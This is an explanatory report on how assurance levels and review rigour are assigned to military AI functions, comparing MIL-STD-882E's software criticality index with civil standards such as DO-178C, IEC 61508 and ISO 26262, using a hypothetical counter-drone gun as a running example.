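# Assurance levels and review rigour for military AI systems

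## Military AI and the idea of an assurance level

An assurance level is a grade that engineers give to one function of a system to set how much analysis, testing and independent checking it needs before use. Makers of airliners and railway signals have used such grades for decades, and the United States military has its own scheme for software. Armed forces now put artificial intelligence into weapons, aircraft and headquarters, and for each new function somebody has to decide how much checking it needs and who may judge that checking sufficient.

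American practice leaves both matters partly open. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a review of ten of the more than 300 AI projects at the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials on six of the ten projects identified risks in operational use. Officials on four said their requirements did not align with the department's six tenets for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after fielding. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* notes that the GAO picked the ten, so the counts show that the problem exists but not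 how common it is.

The tenets, from a 2021 memo, call for oversight, verification and monitoring of AI in general, but do not specify how much verification a gun needs compared with a scheduling tool. Few people are available to decide this case by case. The division that promotes the tenets had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly is the greater danger. The shortage of reviewers and the demand for speed are a fair argument for grading, since it directs checking to the functions whose failure would do the most harm.

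### A gun that defends an air base

Consider a gun at the edge of an air base that shoots down small drones. Radar and cameras follow whatever moves in the sky nearby, and the gun's computer keeps a track of each object, meaning a running record of its position, speed and appearance. A neural network then labels each track as a hostile drone or as some other aircraft. (A neural network is a program that has learned its task from many examples, where an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote.) What happens after the labelling depends on the mode:

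- **Mode A.** The network recommends a target, and an operator fires.
- **Mode B.** The gun fires at a track labelled hostile unless the operator stops it.
- **Mode C.** The gun fires alone.

The main hazard is that the network mistakes a friendly crewed helicopter for a hostile drone. The other is that it misses a real drone. Such a network typically gives each track a score, and the designers choose how high the score must be before the gun treats the track as hostile. Lowering this threshold catches more drones but puts more helicopters at risk, so adjusting it cannot remove both hazards.

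This gun is invented, but similar ones are in service. In July 2026 the Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a robotic machine-gun mount from Allen Control Systems that the Army and Navy already use, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). Its software detects, identifies and tracks a target and then presents it to an operator for approval, as TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* describes. This is mode A. The gun has an effective range of about 800 metres. A drone flying at 50 metres a second crosses that distance in 16 seconds, and in that time the operator has to look at the target, question the software's identification and decide whether to fire. A base commander facing several drones at once might therefore want mode B or C.

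Two details matter for grading a weapon like Bullfrog. The maker told reporters that "robust software protections" prevent fully autonomous engagement. If so, software keeps the gun in mode A, and a fault in that software could be as dangerous as a wrong label. The company's own footage also shows the weapon turning from drones to targets on the ground. A grade for shooting at drones would not cover ground targets, because a grade holds only for stated conditions of use: the places, weather, targets, opponents and tasks that the assessment covered.

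A gun like this also has more than one function to grade. In April 2026 the Army tested software that aims a remotely operated weapon at small drones from a moving vehicle (Barth, 2026, *Armaments Center's new automated fire control proves ability to defeat drones*). Aiming and labelling can fail separately, with different results, so each needs its own grade.

### Hazard, severity and assurance

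The American vocabulary on this subject comes from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the same standard with a first set of changes. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) shows that the additions include a definition of civilian harm and a duty to include measures against it in a system's requirements.

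A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, damage or loss. The network labelling the helicopter a hostile drone is a hazard. A mishap occurs if the gun then hits the helicopter and the crew die. That might still be avoided if, for example, the operator recognises the helicopter or the rounds miss.

Severity is how bad the worst credible result of a failure would be, regardless of how likely it is. It ranges from negligible to catastrophic. Under MIL-STD-882E, a single death or a loss of $10 million or more is enough for the catastrophic category, and the helicopter hazard probably meets both criteria.

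The missed drone fits these definitions less neatly, but the sounder course is to record it alongside the helicopter hazard and grade the function against the worse of the two. If a drone gets past the gun and kills people on the base, one could argue that the deaths are a combat loss, not a mishap, because the enemy intended them. The missed drone would then be a matter for the people who test whether the gun works in battle, and safety engineers could leave it alone. But a safety analysis that counted only the helicopter would rate a gun that never fires as perfectly safe, even though the base relies on the gun and people would die if it failed.

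Assurance is justified confidence that a function will do what it should, based on evidence that other people can inspect. An assurance level sets how much of that evidence a function needs. In the American military scheme, the level is the software criticality index, a number from 1 (most demanding) to 5. Engineers determine it by combining the severity of a possible accident with the degree of control that the software has. Each index requires a level of rigour, which is the set of analysis and test tasks that developers must complete. A more demanding level means that people must examine the software more thoroughly, not that the software is better, and two functions with the same level may differ greatly in how well they work.

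### Why the grade follows the consequence

Safety engineers normally assess hardware hazards by combining severity with probability. They can run a thousand valves until some break, count the failures and estimate how likely another valve is to break. MIL-STD-882E includes a probability scale for this. The lowest level for a hazard that has not been eliminated is "improbable", which generally means less than one chance in a million.

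Software fails because of mistakes in its code rather than from wear. A mistake is in every copy from the first day and has no effect until particular inputs trigger it. Suppose the gun's tracking program confuses two aircraft whenever their paths cross at a shallow angle. This may never happen at a base with one runway, but it may happen every afternoon at a busy base. The code is identical in both places, so it has no single failure rate. Past performance is also a poor guide because programmers write most military software for one application and then keep changing it. The Department of Defense therefore states in the standard that the probability of failure of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". For software, the Department replaces probability with the degree of control that the software exercises.

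Engineers can judge severity from a description of the function before anyone has written code, early enough to plan and budget for the tests. However, a level does not give the probability of a mishap. It rests on the belief that more analysis and testing will find more of the faults, and the standard claims only that completing the tasks raises confidence that the software will perform as its specification requires.

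Testers can measure a neural network's error rate by, for instance, showing the gun's network 10,000 recorded tracks whose true identity they know and counting the wrong labels. The count is useful, but it describes only those tracks. If 20 of them are helicopters, a network that mislabels every helicopter and gets everything else right still scores 99.8 per cent. Testers also cannot safely assume that the error rate will hold in other conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists reasons why it is hard to generalise from particular tests, including that small changes in the input can alter a model's output and that the output depends in complicated ways on the training data. Reviewers should therefore want to see the error rate as evidence, but it cannot replace the grade.

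### Four kinds of military AI

The label "AI" covers both programs that people wrote as explicit rules and programs that learned from data. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense treats rule-based programs as "just software", which ordinary testing can handle. Machine learning is harder to assess. A model that interprets images may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a reviewer generally cannot tell what any one of them does. It helps to sort military AI functions by the job they do, because the job determines what a failure can cause.

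Target recognition software finds objects in sensor data and labels them. The gun's network does this, as does the Army's aided target recognition for drones. The Army trains its drone models on images of targets in a range of environments so that they can spot hidden or camouflaged ones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*. Engineers at the center adapted the tool with an operational unit in 2026 and plan a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. A wrong label does no harm by itself, so its severity depends on who or what acts on it and how much time there is to question it.

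Vehicle control software will steer the collaborative combat aircraft that the Air Force is buying, uncrewed jets that will fly beside crewed fighters. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave one of them, the YFQ-44A, broad tactical instructions and left the onboard software to choose the manoeuvres (ExecutiveGov, *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*). Its sister aircraft, the YFQ-42A, has since fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). A steering fault could make the drone collide with the pilot's own jet. Grading is complicated because the Air Force designed the software interface so that it can swap one company's autonomy program for another's on the same airframe (Air Force Times, 2026, *US Air Force’s CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration*). The worst result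 of a steering failure stays the same after a swap, and so may the grade, but the evidence for the old program is of little use in assessing the new one.

Battle-management aids gather information and propose actions to commanders. The leading American case is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which had more than 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven draws boxes around possible targets, marks friendly forces and no-strike zones, and proposes a weapon for each target (Tom's Hardware, *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*). Palantir says humans select and approve the targets (Newsmax 2026, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*), which would make the software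 a less direct cause of any death. A grader has to find out how much of a check that approval is, because a senior official has put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and one person approving them singly at that rate would have 3.6 seconds for each.

Since December 2025, the Pentagon has offered its staff general-purpose language models, which answer questions and draft text on almost any subject, through a site called GenAI.mil. The number of users rose from 80,000 in that month to 1.5 million in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, and one of the uses officials describe is drafting reports to Congress. An error in such a report is embarrassing, but a person can correct it. The same kind of model can also do much graver work. As of March 2026, Newsmax reported, Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude. A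 model that helps to choose targets needs the assurance level of the targeting function, regardless of its level for drafting reports. Standards therefore assign the level to a function in its setting, not to software in the abstract.

### The checks a weapon already passes

An assurance level is used within a set of separate checks, in which different people answer different questions. Safety boards examine the hazards and how the developers have dealt with them; for weapons that several services will use, DeLuca and Vega cite a joint process under Instruction 5000.69. Developmental testers look for faults and check that the system meets its specification. Operational testers have ordinary users try it under realistic combat conditions to see whether it works for its mission. Military lawyers judge whether the weapon and its intended use comply with the law of war. Under Directive 3000.09,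 senior officials also decide as a matter of policy whether certain autonomous weapons projects may go ahead. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise judgment over the use of force. The system then needs clearance, the formal permission to field it with any limits attached, and an official whose rank depends on the size of the remaining risk must sign to accept that risk.

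Passing one check is little evidence that a system will pass the others. The gun might label every track correctly on a test range but fail operational testing because tired operators approve whatever it recommends. It might do well in both and still be unlawful to use in mode C over a town. The level mainly determines how thorough the safety analysis and its supporting tests are. Lawyers and policy officials would have their own questions about a function at any level.

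The Department of Defense's own rules also look weakest on testing. In December 2025 the GAO compared them with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly. It found that the policies for the programmes that take most of the weapons budget largely omit practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. Starting late is a bigger problem than usual with a neural network, because the training data determines much of its behaviour and testers who arrive after training can only examine the result. This is one reason the department's guidebook calls for test teams from the beginning of development.

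## How civil standards turn the severity of a failure into a level

The civil standards DO-178C (airliner software), IEC 61508 (industrial control equipment) and ISO 26262 (cars) all start from the severity of a failure. They differ in which other factors affect the level, so a military grader who wants to borrow a civil level needs to know how it was set.

### Airliners: from failure condition to software level

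Aircraft engineers start by asking, for each function such as braking or measuring airspeed, what would happen if it stopped, worked wrongly or operated when it shouldn't. They call each answer a failure condition. This step, the functional hazard assessment, is part of ARP4754, the industry's guideline for developing aircraft systems. A companion document, ARP4761, describes methods such as the fault tree, in which engineers work backwards from a failure condition to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

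Complicated software can have simple failure conditions. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, gives the example of a system that predicts sudden changes in wind. Its failure conditions are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. Similarly, the gun's labelling network can label a friendly aircraft as hostile, miss a drone or stop working.

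Engineers then put each failure condition in one of five classes. The class sets how often the condition may occur and which software level applies.

| Failure condition | Typical worst effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 33 |
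| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

The classes and rates come from the FAA. John Rushby's *Explaining Software Certification* gives the same totals for the objectives. The last column comes from Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. Counts of the independent objectives vary (another common set is 30, 18, 5 and 2), so a reviewer should count them in the standard's own tables.

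The figure of one in a billion goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which left a budget of one per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the budget equally among them. The FAA has kept the value but warns that it is not a target for the accident rate. Meeting the value is also not enough, because no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophe.

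These class names do not have the same meanings in military work. If the gun's rounds miss a drone and kill one person on the ground, MIL-STD-882E counts that as catastrophic, but on the FAA's scale it would normally be hazardous.

Engineers can test every possible state of simple equipment. Complex software has too many states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance instead, which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, design and code. This work is more rigorous where the effects of failure are worse. DO-178C, which the industry body RTCA published in 2011 to replace DO-178B, lists the work for software as a set of objectives. Under EASA's guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. The largest increase in objectives is between levels D and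 C, where the number more than doubles. It rises by only nine from C to A, but the number of objectives needing independence rises about fourfold.

### What a higher level buys

One gain is traceability. Developers must link each high-level requirement to more detailed requirements and then to source code, so that the links can be followed in both directions, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. If the gun must never fire towards the control tower, a reviewer can find the lines of code that prevent it. A line that traces back to no requirement is suspicious, because nobody asked for what it does. At level D developers need to trace only to the high-level requirements, but from level C upwards they must trace down to the code.

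Independence means that someone other than the author checks the work (Ansys' *What is DO-178C*). A colleague in the same company can do this, so an objective can be met "with independence" without an outside reviewer.

The third gain is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. At level C, tests must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B. One is a check on machine code that developers cannot trace to any source line, and the other is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

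A condition is a single yes-or-no question in the code, and a decision is the whole expression built from such questions. To achieve MC/DC, testers must make every condition and every decision take both values. They must also show, for each condition, that it can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Suppose the gun's code fires when the track is labelled hostile AND (the operator has approved OR the gun is in mode C, where it fires alone). Four tests are enough:

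| Test | Labelled hostile | Operator approved | Mode C | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Fire |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Hold |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Hold |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Fire |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the label, tests 1 and 3 only in the approval, and tests 3 and 4 only in the mode. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy level B, because they produce both outcomes of the decision. But they would also pass if the programmer had left out everything in the brackets, and the gun would then fire at any track labelled hostile, even without approval. Test 3 catches this mistake. If the conditions are independent, testers need at least one more test than there are conditions. A decision with 20 conditions therefore needs at least 21 tests, while trying every combination would take more than a million.

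MC/DC can still miss a deadly fault. Suppose the programmer misplaces the brackets, so that the gun fires when (the track is labelled hostile AND the operator has approved) OR the gun is in mode C. All four tests pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But in mode C the gun fires at every track, including friendly helicopters. Only a test with a non-hostile track in mode C would reveal the fault. A tester would write that test if the requirements stated that the gun must hold fire on such tracks in mode C.

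This is why the quality of the requirements matters. Under DO-178B and DO-178C, testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure coverage on the code. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that, besides making testing thorough, this forces developers to write requirements about as detailed as the code and exposes code that no requirement can reach. None of this transfers directly to the gun's neural network, whose behaviour depends more on learned numbers than on branches in the code, so engineers have had to adapt these standards for machine learning.

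### IEC 61508: levels with failure rates attached

The International Electrotechnical Commission issued IEC 61508 in 1997 for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems in general. Engineers who use it separate the equipment, such as a chemical tank, from the safety functions that reduce its risk, such as closing a valve when the pressure rises. Each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. SIL 4 is the most demanding, whereas 1 is the most demanding grade on the American military index.

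Each SIL has a band of failure rates, which depends on whether the plant calls on the function more than once a year. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the bands.

| Level | Called on once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Called on more often: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |
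| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |

One way to choose the level is to calculate how much risk the function has to remove. Suppose a tank would burst about once in ten years without protection, and its owner will tolerate one burst in 20,000 years. The valve function must then cut the rate by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in 2,000 calls, which is SIL 3. Severity affects the level through the tolerable rate, because people tolerate deadly bursts less often than bursts that only cause damage. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) contains several other methods, some without numbers, and the choice depends on the industry.

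Somebody has to decide what risk is tolerable, and IEC 61508 defines it by the current values of society. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, gives the example of German roads. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on them, but Germans went on driving, so the roads counted as safe under this definition. An armed force that adopted the method would have to state how many friendly aircraft it was willing to lose to its own guns, and who had agreed to that number.

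According to the equipment maker ABB, a supplier's claim to a SIL depends on the hardware's fault tolerance and on how engineers designed and built the function, as well as on a numerical failure target. The numerical target suits hardware. For software, engineers mostly rely on development methods that become stricter as the SIL rises, much as aircraft developers do.

### ISO 26262: exposure and control

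Carmakers use three ratings instead of one. Under ISO 26262, engineers imagine a fault in a particular driving situation and rate how badly it could hurt someone (severity, S1 to S3), how common the situation is (exposure, E1 to E4) and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm (controllability, C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest). A table in the standard converts the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. Adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, the most demanding level; 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower total, or a zero on any rating, requires only ordinary quality management.

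If a car's automatic emergency braking system brakes hard on a motorway when nothing is in front of the car, a lorry following closely could hit it and kill someone, which is S3. An analyst might judge that the car spends between 1 and 10 per cent of its driving time with a vehicle that close behind at speed, which is E3. Few drivers could prevent the collision, which is C3. The three ratings add up to 9, so the function is ASIL C. A second analyst who estimated more than 10 per cent of driving time would choose E4 and reach ASIL D. An honest disagreement about traffic can therefore change the level, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind each rating.

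Designers can also change the level by modifying the car. If a separate limiter cuts every automatic braking action short, so that the car loses little speed, the collision might cause only light injuries. Severity then falls to S1, the sum to 7 and the braking function to ASIL A, but the limiter has to meet the requirements that no longer apply to the braking function.

The opposite fault, failing to brake for a pedestrian, tends to get a lower rating because the driver is still supposed to be watching the road. The American military scheme gives similar weight to how much control the software has, but its software grade has no equivalent of exposure. Exposure would be hard to rate for the gun anyway, because the number of friendly helicopters near a base can change from week to week. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, argue that military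 vehicle programmes can use the car standard's safety measures and analyses, but they find no direct alignment between the two sets of risk levels.

### Lowering the level of a component

A component can have a lower level than the function it serves if something independent would catch its failure. Under ARP4754A, the 2010 edition of the aviation guideline, if two independent components share a function whose failure would be catastrophic, the designer can develop one to level A and the other to at least level C, or both to level B. Carmakers can similarly meet an ASIL D requirement with two independent ASIL B components.

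Partitioning keeps software components from interfering with each other. AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?* gives an airliner's entertainment software as an example of level E and its radio software as an example of level C. They can keep those levels if the developers show that neither can interfere with the other. Without that evidence, both would need level C, because a fault in the entertainment software could stop the radio software.

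The gun could use the same principle, with a small program, separate from the network, that reads aircraft identification signals and blocks firing at anything that identifies itself as friendly. A wrong label alone would then no longer cause the gun to shoot down a friendly helicopter. That alone doesn't justify lowering the network's level, because the program does nothing about missed drones, which can also kill people. To claim a lower level, a designer has to show that the check covers every serious failure of the component.

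Independence is hard to achieve, even with redundant hardware. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped for lack of fuel, although the aircraft had two fuel computers, each a self-checking pair with a backup. Rushby recounts that both computers had reported faults. The system gave control to the one it rated healthier, but that computer could not send out its commands, and the backups stayed off because the computers had not both reported complete failure. All of the hardware depended on the same flawed rule for choosing which computer had control. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

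Separate programming teams also make related mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, which Daniels and Tudor describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different people write programs to the same requirements. The programs were very reliable individually, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Les Hatton later analysed the same data and found that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times more reliable than a single version. Redundancy therefore helped, but the designers could not calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates. A second network trained on the same images would be a weak safeguard for the gun, because it would probably misidentify the same helicopters.

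### Does more rigour mean fewer dangerous failures?

In aviation the allowable failure rate falls a hundredfold between levels B and A, but the developer meets only two more objectives and has more of the work independently checked. None of those tasks measures a failure rate. Rushby calls it a conundrum that the targets are probabilities while the work concerns only whether the software is correct. Daniels and Tudor quote RTCA's warning in DO-178C that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate", so an engineer who enters one in a billion into a risk calculation because the software is level A is misusing the standard.

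In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway find little compelling evidence that standards such as DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 work, and point out that few people have even defined what working would mean. They do not treat aviation's good record as proof, because careful companies might have built safe software without the standard. They also mention the suggestion that a standard may help mainly by keeping incompetent developers out. If so, a defence ministry that imposed the same objectives on an inexperienced supplier might not get the same results.

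Direct comparisons between levels are scarce. British analysts examined level A and level B code from the C-130J, a military transport aircraft, but Daniels (2019) objects in *Thorough Test Suite?* that they had to do so before the code had been through testing. The defects they found therefore show little about how well the whole process works. A simple count of defects would also mean little, because the categories ran from faults affecting safety of flight to spelling mistakes in documents, as an engineer who took part recalls in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*.

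The main reply is the service record. Daniels and Tudor write that, with a worldwide fleet of about 27,000 commercial jets and nearly 30 years of use, no loss of an airliner in passenger service has been ascribed to DO-178B or DO-178C software that failed to implement its requirements correctly. That record is impressive, but it leaves out accidents in which the software correctly implemented bad requirements, including some of the worst. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a single sensor had failed, as its requirements specified. Other software that correctly implemented bad requirements contributed to runway accidents at Warsaw in 1993 and São Paulo in 2007. A level A process would do just as little to prevent accidents with a gun whose requirements wrongly allowed it to fire on any slow, low-flying track.

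The other reply is that nobody has a better method. Daniels and Tudor object to statistical predictions from past use. A program that mishandles 29 February, if started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without fault before failing on 29 February 2020. This argument supports keeping the process, but it does not show that more of it lowers the failure rate. Daniels and Tudor would add formal methods, in which engineers prove mathematically that code meets its specification, and spend more effort on the requirements.

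Rushby offers a way to connect the two sides, based on the chance that software contains no dangerous fault at all, which rises with more checking. The chance of failure on a given use is the chance that a dangerous fault exists, multiplied by the chance that faulty software fails on that use. Suppose that level A leaves a 1 per cent chance of such a fault, as Rushby does for illustration, and that faulty software would fail once in 1,000 uses. The chance of failure on the next use is then 1 in 100,000, and there is a 99 per cent chance that the software never fails dangerously, however long it is used. After 5,000 uses without a failure, the chance that the fault is present falls to about 1 in 15,000, because faulty software would probably have failed by then.

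This is the most convincing account of why rigour should help, and it explains why operators can gain confidence gradually as a fleet grows. But nobody has measured the 1 per cent. In 2011 Rushby thought the true failure rate of recent aircraft software might be about one in 10 million hours or worse, at least a hundred times the target for catastrophic failures. The calculation also assumes that the software and its surroundings stay the same. If a gun's makers retrain its network every month, or the gun moves to a base with different aircraft, its earlier record is much weaker evidence.

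Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that aircraft and car developers can point to compliance with a standard as indirect support for a claim about risk. They found no equivalent standard yet for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, so its developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

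## Assigning a level to military software: severity and degree of control

Engineers judge a function's severity and the software's degree of control, then look up the pair in a MIL-STD-882E matrix to find the software criticality index. The lookup takes seconds, so most disputes are about the two judgments.

The scheme covers neural networks, although it was designed with ordinary programs in mind. The Department of Defense defines software as computer instructions and data, which includes a network's learned weights. The definition also covers commercial and reused products, so a network needs a grade even if the supplier bought it from someone else.

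Department rules require a programme's lead systems engineer to apply the standard's method, as DeLuca and Vega note, but a contractor has to do only what the contract requires. If the contract cites the standard without naming any of its optional tasks, the contractor has to follow the definitions and general requirements, which include the severity scale and the matrix. The functional hazard analysis, on which the judgments of severity and degree of control both depend, is one of the optional tasks (Task 208), so a reviewer should check that the contract names it.

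### Listing the ways a function can fail

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) turns the standard into a task list and describes this analysis step by step. Engineers break the system into parts and list everything each part does. They compare this list with the specification and search the hardware literature for functions nobody asked for, which are common in commercial components. They also list what the system must never do.

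They then ask what would happen if each function failed in any of four ways. For the gun's labelling network, the answers might be:

| Type of failure | Example | Worst credible result |
|---|---|---|
| The function does not happen | The network stops, and tracks carry no label | A drone gets through and kills people on the base |
| It gives a wrong result | The network labels a helicopter hostile | The gun shoots down the helicopter |
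| It happens out of sequence | The network labels a track before the tracking program has separated two aircraft flying close together | The helicopter inherits the drone's label |
| It happens at the wrong time | The label arrives after the drone has crossed the gun's range | A drone gets through |

The function's severity is the worst one in its list. If that is catastrophic or critical, the function is safety-critical. Engineers then find the software that carries out the function, because that software has to meet the function's level.

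The program that keeps the gun in mode A needs its own entry on the list. It is easy to omit because it has no visible effect when it works.

Airliner engineers working under ARP4761 also use the name functional hazard assessment or analysis, but the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities warn that the civil and military versions have different purposes. The civil version mainly identifies hazards, whereas the military version identifies all the functions, picks out those that matter for safety and locates them in the software. One document can serve both purposes if it is designed to, but a reviewer should not assume that an aircraft maker's existing analysis does.

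### The severity category

| Category | Death or injury | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to just under $1 million |
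| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Less than $100,000 |

Meeting one criterion is enough to assign a severity level. The criteria also include environmental damage, which ranges from irreversible and significant to minimal. Financial loss includes repairs, clean-up, the cost of injuries and any known fines.

Engineers determine the index using the severity the failure would have without any safeguards. If the gun has a separate program that blocks fire at aircraft identifying themselves as friendly, engineers still rate the labelling failure as catastrophic. Safeguards affect the index only through the control category.

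The current edition, Change 1 of September 2023, added civilian harm, carrying out an action plan from 2022. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) reports that the plan called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch or adjusting its yield. The new wording that Hales lists is more general. It defines civilian harm as death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects that are not military objectives, resulting from military operations during hostilities. Engineers should also consider wider effects, such as the loss of essential services, "to the extent practicable". The examples of requirements that a programme must identify, write into the specification and pass on to subcontractors now include requirements to limit civilian harm. For the gun, one such requirement might be that it never fires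 at a low angle towards the neighbouring town.

Hales lists no change to the tables. A civilian's death was already rated catastrophic, because the severity scale does not distinguish between victims. But if stray rounds cut off a town's water, that is civilian harm under the new definition, and the scale counts only the repair cost or any injuries that engineers expect to follow.

### The software control category

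| Category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | Controls hardware that could cause a mishap, with no possibility that anyone or anything else will detect the error and step in |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another program must complete, or provides information for critical decisions; in either case, there are redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition |
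| 4 Influential | Provides information that an operator uses in making decisions, but the operator does not have to act to avoid a mishap |
| 5 No safety impact | Controls nothing that matters for safety and provides no information that does |

"Autonomous" here describes the software's degree of control, whether or not it uses artificial intelligence. A simple timer that sets off a charge is category 1 if nothing can stop it, while a large neural network that drafts leave rosters is category 5.

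The definition for operators in category 2 is flawed. It assumes that "the time available does not exceed the time required" for an adequate response, which literally means that the operator has just enough time or too little, whereas the category depends on there being enough. The programme should therefore state both the time available and the time required. A fast drone may cross the gun's range in 16 seconds, so the operator must be able to recognise a wrong label and stop the gun in less time than that, with a margin.

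Combining the category with the severity gives the index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Almost any function that helps to aim or fire a weapon could kill somebody, so it belongs in the catastrophic column. The level assigned to weapon software therefore depends almost entirely on the control category. The matrix sets the minimum work that engineers need to do before they can assess the software's contribution to risk. The Department warns that the matrix is not itself a risk assessment, although it looks like one.

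### The tasks, and the price of skipping them

| Index | Required analysis | Required testing | Risk recorded if the tasks are not done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
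| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

These entries are too brief to plan from, but the 2018 guide gives more detail. At index 1, analysts check the code for problems such as unused code, parallel processes that corrupt each other's data, and deadlocks that could freeze a safety function. In testing, the software has to do its job on time and in the right order, in both normal and abnormal conditions, and do nothing the developers did not intend. It should also detect its own faults, keep them from spreading, and report them to whoever has to respond.

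In the guide's task table, developers trace safety requirements to the hazards behind them at every index from 4 to 1. At indices 3 to 1, the developers' own specialists also jointly review those requirements for correctness and completeness. Even at index 1, a buyer who wants someone other than the developer to review the requirements has to put that in the contract. Under DO-178C, by contrast, the number of objectives needing independence rises with the level.

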